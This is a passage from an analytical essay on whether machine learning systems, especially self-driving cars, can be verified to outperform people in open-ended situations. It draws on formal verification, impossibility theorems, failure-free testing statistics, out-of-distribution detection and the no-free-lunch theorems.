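A television that shows random static fails the first condition, because an observer soon learns that it is static and is no longer surprised. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random patterns fails the second, because earlier patterns don't help the observer predict later ones. Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended for human experts, who were surprised by its successive strategies and learned from them. An oracle who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in its play. A large number of possible tasks doesn't guarantee open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA, an agent trained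 in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, stopped producing much novelty after about a month.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts this definition but notes that it is subjective because observers differ in what they find novel. Hughes and colleagues answer that the claim becomes measurable once someone specifies the observer.

The definition was meant for systems that make things, but it can also describe situations that a system has to face, with traffic as the source and the tester as the observer. Traffic is novel in this sense if a tester's model of it from 2020 fits traffic in 2025 badly and in 2030 worse. Novelty is the condition that makes verification difficult. Learnability matters because if the past were no guide, neither people nor machines could prepare, and there would be little skill to compare.

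Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They study bandits, simple environments where an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward whose average it does not know. They define the bit-equivalent of a reward level as the least information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to choose an action with that expected reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent keeps growing in proportion to time.

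A situation can offer infinitely many actions without being open-ended. If the average reward of each action is drawn independently from the same distribution, an agent that has had T turns can reach only reward levels that require at most about log T of information, which grows ever more slowly. In Zhu and Van Roy's toy example of an open-ended environment, the agent has infinitely many switches, each of which adds an unknown amount to the reward. The amount is negative on average, so the agent has to find out which switches are worth turning on, and there are always more to find.

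### Do neural networks only interpolate?

People often say that neural networks interpolate, or fill the gaps between their training examples, and fail beyond them. Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, calls their failure at extrapolation "absolute". He concludes that they cannot function in an open world, where more data would only widen the range of interpolation.

The slogan is hard to assess without a definition of where the range ends. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses a geometric one. It treats an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The convex hull of a training set consists of all weighted averages of its points, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates when a new case falls inside the hull and extrapolates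 when it falls outside.

When cases have many dimensions, almost every new case lies outside the hull of the earlier ones. Suppose a researcher measures 1,000 people on 1,000 unrelated traits. The next person has a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a record, high or low, on a given trait, so the chance of setting no record on any of them is only about 14%. To be inside the hull, the person must also set no record on any weighted mixture of the traits, which is much less likely.

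Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, new points almost surely fall outside the hull of the training set unless it has more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples. For d = 100 this is roughly 11 trillion, and even a 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 dimensions. They found the same pattern in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when they described each photograph by values from inside a trained network. The hull of the training images contained 90% of the test images when they used 10 of the 512 values, 26% with 20 values, and 1% with 30.

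This holds even if the test images come from the same distribution as the training images, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted. An ordinary clear-day photograph, the least novel case in the list above, therefore counts as extrapolation. Networks handle many such photographs well, so the slogan is false on this definition. But the result doesn't show that networks can cope with scooters or new traffic rules, because if nearly everything is outside the hull, being outside it doesn't indicate how strange a case is.

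In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) argues that Balestriero and colleagues measured in the wrong space. A runner who is between two others on a circular track is not on the straight line between them, and data can curve through a high-dimensional space in the same way. He trained a second network to compress the 128 values in an image classifier's last hidden layer into a few numbers. Eight numbers, or even four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in this smaller space most test images did lie inside the hull of the training examples. An image's closeness to training examples predicted whether the classifier was right better than whether the image was inside the hull.

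Both sides accept the geometry but disagree about which space matters. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can create a false appearance of interpolation. They showed that common methods for plotting the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions place some corners inside the hull of the others, although none lies there in the original space. Bonnasse-Gahot's check on accuracy partly addresses this concern, but he used small networks on handwritten digits and tiny photographs. *Over-parameterization* (2022) takes an intermediate position, finding that image classification requires extrapolation even with 64 features, to an extent that is "significant yet limited".

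Networks tend to do better on cases close to their training data, where closeness depends on how the network represents them. This part of the slogan is defensible, but it is much weaker than Tsimenidis's claim. A network need not fail on a case that people find new, because it may represent that case as similar to ones in its training data.

### Three hard examples

A Go board has 361 points, each of which is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. That is too many to list, but a tester can sample positions from games between ordinary players. A new position from such a game is therefore novel only in the first degree, and handling it requires local generalisation on Chollet's scale. Zhu and Van Roy prove that a bandit with finitely many actions is never open-ended. If we treat each complete strategy for Go as one action, and the rules forbid repeating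 a position, their reasoning also applies to Go. AlphaGo can still be open-ended for human experts in the sense used by Hughes and colleagues, who describe what a limited observer can still learn about a finite game. They add that novelty and learnability give "no guarantee of coverage", and cite the attacks on Go programs as evidence. An opponent who searches for weaknesses makes Go a source of novelty in the sixth degree, even though the rules stay the same.

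The traffic lights on a trailer are different because the parts are familiar and only the arrangement is new. Lehman and colleagues list them among the rare situations that confuse self-driving cars but seem mundane to people. Until someone reports such a trailer, it may be new to both the car and its developers. Once the developers add pictures of it to the training set, it is no longer novel in Chollet's stricter sense, even though nothing on the road has changed. The example is also a reason not to treat similarity to the training data as safety. The lamps on the trailer look just like those in the training images, so a system could brake for them. Driving is open-ended because the supply of odd loads like this one is endless.

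A plastic bag blowing across the road is on the same list, but it is a weak example of open-endedness. It is a new kind of object for the detectors in the first section, which had labels only for cars, buses, trucks and people, but an ordinary case for a system trained on many bags, however erratically it moves. Bags are still difficult to handle, because it is hard to judge an object's weight from a camera image, and driving into a rock is worse than braking for a bag. But people can write a test for this. Engineers could release a thousand bags on a test track and compare the machine's braking with that of human drivers.

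### Every test is a finite list

A test consists of finitely many cases, and somebody either chose them or designed the procedure that produced them. In an open-ended setting, a test can therefore include only the surprises that its author thought of. *TerraLingua* (2026), which studies communities of language-model agents, describes a similar problem with definitions of open-endedness. Most require researchers to fix the dimensions of analysis in advance, but open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions that nobody can fully anticipate. Lehman and colleagues similarly object that most research on robustness deals with limited classes of risk that the experimenter foresaw.

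SAIL-ON partly addressed the problem by having one group create the novelties and another build the agents that had to cope with them. This can keep the test new to the developers, but the first group still has to invent it. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* acknowledges that the programme's eight levels may not cover every possible novelty. Molineaux and colleagues want to generate novelties automatically, because experts have so far built such tests by hand for one environment at a time. Their formal language can describe an unlimited number of changes, so nobody has to think of each one. But somebody still has to choose the language's vocabulary, and the generator cannot produce changes that the vocabulary cannot express. The rates at which it produces changes also need not match the rates at which they occur in the world.

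A test can provide evidence about cases it doesn't contain if it measures an ability that carries over to them. A driving test, for example, covers only some of the situations a learner will meet on the road. Chollet takes the same idea from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, where examiners use varied, unfamiliar tasks to infer an ability broader than skill at any one of them. If the test cases were new to the machine and unforeseen by its developers, success on them is evidence about how it would handle other unforeseen cases.

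Researchers can also check how much a test's result depends on its author's imagination. They could commission cases from many people who work separately and have different backgrounds, give the same cases to humans and machines, and see whether results on some authors' cases predict results on the others'. If the machine's lead over people is about the same for every author, the choice of author matters little. If the lead varies widely, the variation is a rough measure of the uncertainty that a test by one author would hide. Recordings of real traffic could provide another set of cases to compare, since they contain events that nobody imagined.

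This answer is good but incomplete, because authors who live at the same time share some blind spots, and recordings contain only the past. The authors also have to include people who are trying to make the machine fail. Any number of ordinary Go players could have written test positions for KataGo without finding the cyclic attack. A driving examiner also relies on the record of millions of licensed drivers, which shows how people who pass the test later cope with surprises. That record is evidence about the learner because the learner has the same kind of brain. A new kind of machine has no such record at first, so the same result on the same test is weaker evidence about the machine than about the learner.

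## What can count as verification

Verification means establishing a claim about a system to a stated standard. A mathematician accepts only a proof, while a drug regulator accepts a trial with a small, known chance of giving a wrong answer. For the claim that a machine outperforms people, the standard determines what evidence is needed and often whether anyone could collect it.

### Proving a property of a network

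In formal verification, a computer searches for a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property. For a neural network, the property consists of a precondition, which describes a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the acceptable outputs. A proof must show that every input in the set leads to an acceptable output, including inputs that nobody has tried.

An invented network is small enough to check by hand. It takes the distance d in metres to an obstacle and returns a braking force b between 0 and 1:

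b = 0.06 × max(0, 20 − d) − 0.02 × max(0, 10 − d)

The precondition is that d lies between 0 and 10, and the postcondition is that b is at least 0.5. Testing a thousand distances would still leave gaps between them, so a verifier calculates bounds on b instead. Over the whole range, the first maximum is at least 10 and the second is at most 10, so b is at least 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. This bound is too low to prove the property because it combines the first term at d = 10 with the second term at d = 0, which cannot occur together. The verifier therefore splits the range. Between 0 and 5, b is at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and between 5 and 10 it is at least 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Together these bounds prove the property for every distance from 0 to 10.

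Real tools do the same with better bounds and far more splits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between these tools, and the winner combined bounds and splits in this way. Each max(0, ·) unit may require another split, so the work can grow very quickly. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) recounts, so every known method needs exponentially growing work in the worst case.

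The worst case doesn't always occur. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that could handle networks ten times larger than earlier tools could, and tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns aircraft of collisions. The ACAS Xu networks in the 2026 contest have 5 inputs and about 13,000 parameters. The contest also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

The properties have remained modest. In one set of problems, the tools had to prove that a network's label for a small photograph stays the same if every colour value changes by at most 1/255. The two networks were vision transformers that the contest's contributors had deliberately made shallow and narrow, and the networks labelled only about 60% of ordinary test photographs correctly. Such a proof is useful against tampering but does not show that the label is right.

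Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results, so the proofs apply to an idealised network. Ladner and colleagues had to revise the contest's rules for cases where rounding could determine whether an apparent counterexample was real. Verifiers can also contain errors, and the contest awarded 10 points for a correct answer but deducted 150 for an incorrect one.

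### Why good driving has no specification

To prove that a self-driving car drives better than a human, engineers would first need a precondition that covers traffic. The car's network receives pixels, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a child about to step out from behind a van. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon et al., 2026) says that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to formalise, and that individual pixels have no meaning that a rule could refer to.

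One way to avoid specifying inputs pixel by pixel is to have a second network generate the images. For one of the contest's benchmarks, researchers trained a generator that turns a distance and four other numbers into a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. They joined it to a network that estimates the distance from the image. A verifier can then check that the estimate is close to the true distance for whole ranges of those five numbers. The proof covers every image the generator can produce within those ranges, but not every image a real camera can take.

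The postcondition is no easier to specify. In his 2025 talk *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich notes that a learned component often has no explicit specification of correctness apart from its training data. He also gives an example of how a system can satisfy a simple rule without serving its purpose. A car required to stay at least two metres from pedestrians still complies if a pedestrian has to jump out of its way.

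Comparing machines with people also requires measurements that a proof cannot replace. Case-by-case superiority requires m(x) ≤ h(x), where m(x) and h(x) are the probabilities that the machine and a person make a mistake in case x. Once engineers have defined a mistake, they can in principle work out m(x) from the program, but somebody has to measure h(x) in people. For example, engineers might prove that a car always brakes within 0.2 seconds of detecting an obstacle, and psychologists might find that drivers take longer. Together, these results would be good evidence that the car reacts faster, but they would not show whether it detects the obstacle or whether it should brake.

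In exceptional cases, the rules of a task define the best possible result. A program that checks every continuation in noughts and crosses provably never loses, and no person can guarantee a better result, so nobody needs to measure how well people play. Go also has exact rules, but it has too many continuations to check them all, and driving in traffic has no equivalent of a final score.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

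Several authors argue that verifying AI is impossible in principle, and many of their arguments build on Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem shows that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey such results in *Impossibility Results in AI* and list the "unverifiability" of intelligent agents as a corollary of Rice's theorem.

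Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for all programs, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a property of one particular program, as the braking example shows. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a stated standard, but that developers can construct provably aligned models from a finite set of proven operations. They conclude that developers should build the guarantee into the design instead of trying to establish it afterwards.

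Brcic and Yampolskiy also record how well established each result is. They mark the claim that an intelligent system's decisions cannot be fully explained as unproven, and the claim that AI is uncontrollable as proven only under degenerate conditions. They note that the second proof applies equally to controlling a human, or even oneself. They conclude that 100% guarantees of safety are unobtainable but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". One reason they give is that nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. This matters more for a driverless car than Rice's theorem does, because any proof about how the car behaves on a real road relies on a model of the road that may be wrong.

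Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who reads a program and decides whether it may run. Suppose the program must never open a certain safe. A program that searches for a solution to a puzzle and opens the safe only if it finds one is harmless exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A rulebook that cleared every harmless program with machine-checkable evidence would therefore also prove that every unsolvable puzzle is unsolvable, which Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. One of Pérez-Acle's examples opens the safe only if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody can currently certify this program, because whether such a number exists is an open problem. Violations are easier to establish, since anyone who sees the safe open has proof.

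The theorem assumes that programs can express any computation and may use unlimited time and memory, that the rule concerns visible behaviour, and that checkable evidence must support every verdict. If programs may run for only T steps, a checker can decide every case by running the program for T steps. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker must do nearly that much work on some programs to always be right. One such program runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

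These assumptions don't fit a detector that turns one image into one list of boxes, because it performs a fixed number of operations and stops. They fit programs that an AI agent writes and submits, and equally programs that people write. The obstacle also seems to be rare without an adversary. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs he could classify as safe or unsafe, running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. The obstacle arose with programs built to defeat a particular checker, much as the cyclic attack came from a program trained to defeat KataGo.

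Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a broader claim on weaker grounds. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Hasan encodes a single interaction as a string x, made up of an input, the AI system's output and a policy such as a minimum stopping distance. He assumes that compliant interactions are plentiful, so some are very complex. He then shows that, for any fixed proof system that proves only true statements and any large enough n, the proof system cannot prove for any x that x complies with the policy and has a complexity above n. If such a proof existed, a program much shorter than n could find it by searching through all proofs and then print x, so the complexity of x would be below n after all.

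Hasan's theorem rules out proofs that an interaction is both compliant and above a certain complexity. The obstacle is proving the complexity, since Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove high complexity beyond some limit. It therefore does not follow, as Hasan concludes, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. The sensor record of a rainy street may be almost impossible to compress, but an engineer can check whether the car kept its stopping distance by looking up the speed and the gap and doing some arithmetic. Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof of compliance to each interaction, which presupposes that such proofs exist. His theorem also concerns certifying single interactions, not predicting how a particular car will behave in new ones.

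Other results concern how much computation verification takes. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a proof by Agarwal that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks and undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no verification method can be fast, complete and free of false approvals at the same time. According to both papers, particular properties or restricted systems may still be easy to verify.

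None of these theorems shows that machines are worse than people, or harder to verify. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which inspired Hasan's work, concludes that AI systems are limited "in ways similar to humans" in what they can prove. Nobody has proved that a licensed driver will act safely in every situation, either. The theorems give good reason to reject a promise of universal certification, but they don't settle whether a machine makes fewer mistakes than people, which is a statistical question.

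### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a machine fails in a share R of cases and testers draw n cases independently. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − R)^n. Testers can claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below R if a machine with a rate of R or more would pass the whole test with probability at most 1 − C:

(1 − R)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − R). When R is small, ln(1 − R) is very close to −R, so the number of failure-free trials needed is

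n ≈ −ln(1 − C)/R

If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the "rule of three", and it works because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 failure-free trials, or about 46,000 for 99% confidence. If they plan a test that tolerates one failure, they need about 47,400 trials for 95% confidence.

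A failed test is weak evidence that people are better, because a machine can be better than this standard and still fail. If its true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the rate that the testers want to rule out, its chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure is about 22%. To have an 80% chance of passing, it needs a failure rate of about one in 134,000.

Researchers also have to measure the human failure rate. If people fail about once in 10,000 cases, researchers need to observe roughly 96 human failures to estimate the rate to within 20%. That takes about a million trials, and running them with people can cost more than testing the system.

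Such tests are impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Dietterich uses one death in 10^8 hours as an example of an acceptable risk for an autonomous lorry on a motorway. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 10^-8 failures per hour for safety-critical tasks in general, and states that AI components cannot currently achieve it. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes 300 million hours without a failure, which is about 34,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for a thousand machines running day and night. This supports a slightly different conclusion from Sifakis's, that even if a component achieved this rate, nobody could show it by testing alone.

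In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini warned that a long failure-free record is weaker evidence of reliability than people tend to think. If testers start with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, then after T hours without a failure, the chance of another T hours without one is only about 50%. Stronger claims need evidence from outside the test, such as how engineers designed the system.

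*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows why testers can't verify a highly reliable system faster by testing its redundant programs separately. Suppose two separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails only if both do. If their failures are independent, the joint rate is one in 10^8 hours, and testers would only have to establish the two individual rates. But separate programmers may find the same problems difficult and make the same mistakes. To confirm independence, testers would have to observe how often both programs fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. This problem is at least as serious for two networks trained on the same data.

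All these figures assume that the trials resemble later use and that the system stays the same. If a machine passes 30,000 trials and one case in 10,000 involves an electric scooter, the test would contain about three scooters. Passing three trials shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate for scooters is below 63%. If scooters later become common, the trials no longer support the claim of one failure in 10,000, even though the calculation was correct. Retraining the network has a similar effect, because the old trials tested a different function. Developers can argue that a small update leaves most behaviour unchanged, but they need evidence beyond the formula to show it.

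### Stating where the claim applies

Engineers often respond by making a smaller claim, limited to an operating domain. This is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. Dietterich says traditional safety engineering starts by defining this domain. For an autonomous lorry, engineers then list scenarios, such as a car cutting in from the left, and possible harms, such as a front or rear collision. They estimate how probable and severe each harm is, decide what risk is acceptable, divide the requirements among the lorry's parts, and test both the parts and the whole. Machine learning developers, by contrast, have often collected as much data as they could from any available source, with no guarantee that it covers the intended conditions.

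An operating domain makes the comparison with people more precise, since the human baseline can come from the same roads and weather. The situation is still open-ended, because a domain excludes known difficulties much better than surprises. Engineers can exclude snow, night and city streets because they can recognise them in advance, but they cannot exclude every odd load on a trailer, since such loads also turn up on dry motorways at noon.

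The evidence for a bounded claim usually comes in several forms, and engineers combine it in a structured safety argument, or safety case. They break the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with a proof, a test or a record. For the claim that a lorry has fewer serious crashes than human drivers on dry motorways, the parts might be:

- The planning program keeps a safe distance from every object on the list it receives. Engineers can prove this.
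- The detector puts nearly every relevant object on the list. This needs a statistical test on motorway images.
- The lorry notices when it is about to leave its operating domain and stops safely. Engineers can test this on a track.
- The crash rate for human drivers comes from the same kind of road. Researchers can take this from accident records.

Zheng and colleagues recommend this kind of modular reasoning, in which each part has a guarantee that depends on stated assumptions about the others. Critics can see exactly where to object, and engineers know which part to repeat when something changes. But the doubts about each part add up. If the whole claim needs all four parts and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 20%. A more basic weakness is that the argument may lack a necessary part even if every part it includes is sound. In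 the lorry example, no part covers a driver behind who doesn't expect such early braking.

### Recognising unfamiliar cases

A system doesn't have to handle every surprise if it can recognise one and hand over to a person or stop. Zheng and colleagues propose monitoring for surprises where complete verification is infeasible, with fallbacks that include asking a human for help and switching to a more cautious mode. The claim to verify then covers the whole arrangement, including the people.

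A common method for detecting unfamiliar cases measures how far a new case is from the nearest training case and raises an alarm if the distance is large. Distances between raw pixels are of little use, so engineers measure distances between the internal values that a trained network computes for each case. But a network learns only the features it needs for its task. Dietterich reports an experiment with Guyer in which a network trained on six kinds of image was then given four new kinds. Many of the new images fell among the clusters of familiar ones, where no distance rule could pick them out. Dietterich expects networks trained on much broader data to represent new objects better, but adds that "no method can guarantee to detect all novelty".

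Fang, Li and colleagues explain why in mathematical terms in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024, extending their 2022 conference paper). A classifier has to sort familiar cases into known classes and put everything else into one extra class, but its training set contains only familiar cases. They call the task learnable if there is a method whose expected error, for every mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases under consideration, approaches the lowest its available rules allow as the training set grows.

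Fang and colleagues prove that when familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap, no method can learn to detect the unfamiliar ones in general. For example, a blurred shape could be a bicycle, which was in the training data, or a scooter, which wasn't. Whether it is better to raise an alarm depends on how many scooters there will be, and the training data contains no information about that. Even without overlap, the task is not always learnable. For fully connected networks, a basic type, it is then learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the result is only modestly reassuring, because the definition of learnability doesn't limit the amount of training data and the number of possible images is enormous. The results are more encouraging for images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in content and style. Fang and colleagues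 conclude that engineers need different detectors for different settings.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition, which allows the number of examples needed to vary with the distributions. This helps explain why detectors often work well in practice. It is less useful for verification, because engineers who don't know the unfamiliar distribution can't tell whether they have enough examples.

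Conformal prediction gives a numerical guarantee, but under a condition that surprises can violate. Suppose engineers set aside 99 cases with known answers and score each by how badly the correct answer fits the network's prediction. They use the 95th smallest score as a threshold. For a new case, the system returns every answer that scores no higher than the threshold, and it can hand the case over if there is more than one. The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. The score of its correct answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the returned set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 95%.

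Conformal prediction works for any network, though a badly trained one will return long lists of answers. Its guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the data used for calibration, and the first scooter in a city is not exchangeable with images collected before scooters existed. Even when this condition holds, a guarantee that the list contains the right answer 95% of the time is only an average, and the failures may all occur in the same rare kind of case.

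Imperfect detection can still be valuable. Take again the hypothetical machine that makes mistakes in 0.2% of familiar cases and 20% of unfamiliar ones, while people make mistakes in 1% of both. Suppose it also wrongly hands over 1% of familiar cases to people, who make mistakes in 1% of the cases they take over.

| Unfamiliar cases | Mistakes per 100,000 cases, machine alone | Mistakes if it hands over 50% of unfamiliar cases | Mistakes if it hands over 90% of unfamiliar cases | Mistakes by people alone |
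|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 299 | 259 | 221 | 1,000 |
| 4% | 992 | 620 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 2,180 | 1,237 | 477 | 1,000 |

With a detection rate of 90%, the arrangement outperforms people even if one case in ten is unfamiliar, but with a rate of 50% it does not. Testers can measure this rate only on unfamiliar cases they already have, and it may be much lower for kinds they have not yet encountered. The assumption about people is also optimistic, because a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour and then has two seconds to understand a strange situation will probably make more mistakes than one who was driving all along.

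A machine's own confidence is not a safe substitute for detection. In the cyclic attack, KataGo's confidence often collapsed only after it was too late for a human player to step in.

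## The argument that finite training cannot cover every case

It only makes sense for a machine to hand unfamiliar cases to people if people handle them better. A common argument implies that nobody could ever show otherwise. It combines points that several authors have made separately:

1. Every training set is finite.
2. An open-ended situation can produce an unlimited number of cases.
3. Success on the training set does not settle how well a system will do in cases outside it.
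4. People do not have this weakness, or have less of it.

Therefore, nobody can show that a machine learning system does as well as people in open-ended situations.

The first premise is true of every system, including one trained on the whole web. Even a system that keeps learning while in use has learned from only finitely many cases at any moment. The rest of the argument is harder to assess.

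### More scenes than anyone can photograph

Fifty independent yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining or whether a cyclist is in view, allow 2^50 road scenes, or about 10^15. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, call this growth a combinatorial explosion and give a more extreme example. A graphics program can draw a single object using 13 parameters for things like camera position, lighting and texture. If each parameter can take 1,000 values, the program can draw 10^39 pictures. A person sees roughly 10^9 images a year, at 30 per second. At that rate, it would take over a million years to see all the road scenes and about 10^30 years to see every picture of the one object.

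A training set can leave out cases that matter a lot. Yuille and Liu describe a test in which a detector trained on ordinary photographs had to find a sofa in computer-generated scenes. Its average precision, a score between 0 and 1, ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the camera angle. They also note that data sets for training self-driving cars almost never contain babies sitting in the road.

Landgrebe and Smith similarly argue that a neural network cannot model human dialogue because nobody can collect representative samples to train it on. In a reply to critics, they add that after very few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy.

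The precision of a test score depends on the size of the random sample, not on how many cases exist, so having many cases does not in itself prevent testing. Yuille and Liu therefore go too far when they write that testing on random samples becomes impractical once the number of possible images is combinatorially large. Their point holds for rare disasters, since a few thousand random road scenes will almost certainly not include a baby in the road. This is why they recommend looking for a system's worst failures, as engineers do with aircraft.

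Open-ended situations are difficult because nobody can draw a random sample of them. The number of possible medical scans is also astronomical, yet Yuille and Liu themselves expect neural networks to do very well on medical images, where the context varies little (the pancreas is always close to the duodenum).

### Four rules that fit the same six cases

The claim that success in training shows nothing about other cases is a version of the problem of induction, which the philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. When people expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has, they assume that the cases they haven't observed resemble the ones they have. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that it is circular to defend this assumption on the grounds that it has worked so far, because that defence also infers the future from the past.

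An invented example shows what this means for a learning system. A program has to decide whether a car should brake, based on three facts about an object and the road. There are eight possible cases, and the training set contains six of them:

| Is the object in the car's lane? | Is it solid? | Is the road wet? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Drive on |
| No | No | Yes | Drive on |
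| No | Yes | No | Drive on |
| No | Yes | Yes | Drive on |
| Yes | No | No | Drive on |
| Yes | Yes | No | Brake |
| Yes | No | Yes | Not in the training set |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the training set |

Each of the two missing cases has two possible answers, so four rules fit the training set perfectly:

- Brake for solid objects in the lane.
- Brake for solid objects in the lane, but only when the road is dry.
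- Brake for solid objects in the lane and, when the road is wet, for anything else in the lane as well.
- When the road is dry, brake for solid objects in the lane. When it is wet, brake only for objects in the lane that are not solid.

All four rules fit the six cases equally well, though anyone who drives will prefer the first. With 50 features, even after 12,424 different scenes, 2^(2^50 − 12,424) rules still fit, a number with about 340 trillion digits.

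This supports the premise, though in a narrower sense than it may seem. The trained program gives a definite answer in all eight cases, and a tester can run it to see its answers in the two cases missing from the training set. But the training set doesn't show whether those two answers are right.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others formalized this observation in the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose that each of the four braking rules is equally likely to be correct. Whatever the program answers in the two missing cases, one rule makes both answers right, two rules make one of them right, and one rule makes both wrong. On average, the program is right half the time, the same as guessing, whether it follows the first rule or the absurd last one.

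This result depends on treating all the rules as equally likely. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) derives it from a more general formula. For a program that has settled on a rule h, the formula amounts to

expected accuracy = Σ P(f | d) A(h, f)

The sum runs over every possible rule f. P(f | d) is the probability that f is the correct rule, given the training data d, and A(h, f) is the share of unseen cases on which h and f agree. If each of the four rules has a probability of 25%, the expected accuracy is 50% for every h. If the first rule has a probability of 85% and the others 5% each, a program that follows the first rule has an expected accuracy of 90%, and one that follows the last has 10%. How well a program generalises depends on how likely the rules it selects are to hold in the real world, and the six cases alone cannot determine which rules are likely.

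*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that equal probability is a strong assumption, because it means the correct answers have so little structure that learning some of them gives no information about the rest. Suppose someone fills in the correct answers to a long list of yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Under a bound in the same paper, the chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than the list could print it is at most 2^−19, or about one in 500,000. Almost all the worlds in the average are therefore patternless noise, in which nobody could learn to drive. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* notes that taking the No Free Lunch theorems at face value would make general intelligence futile, which contradicts our experience.

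Another version of the theorem holds without this assumption. For every learning method, there is a task on which it will probably do badly, although some other method does perfectly. This rules out a method that is best at everything, but a method can still be good at real-world tasks. Learned systems often are, and why is a separate question.

The same reasoning applies to testing. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, preferring methods that do well on held-out data must itself correspond to an assumption about which rules are probable. A good test record, like a person's clean driving record, therefore justifies a prediction only when combined with some assumption about the world.

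### Do people escape the problem?

People also learn from finite experience. At a billion images a year, a 40-year-old has seen about 4 × 10^10 images, a tiny fraction of 10^39. People are born with some knowledge from evolution, but that knowledge also came from a finite number of ancestors. If all four braking rules were equally likely, a person who knew only the six cases would be right half the time in the other two, as the program would.

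In practice, a person would choose the first rule and be right, because they already know that rain doesn't make a wall any softer. This knowledge helps people with the six cases, but it doesn't exempt them from the problem of induction. The fourth premise is therefore plausible only in its weaker form, that people bring better assumptions to new cases than machines do. Whether they do may depend on the machine.

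The psychologist Gary Marcus collected some of the best-known evidence for this argument. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he recounts experiments from 1997 in which he trained small neural networks to return whatever number he gave them. He presented the numbers in binary and trained the networks only on even ones. They then returned some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, they returned 14. Adding more units or layers did not help.

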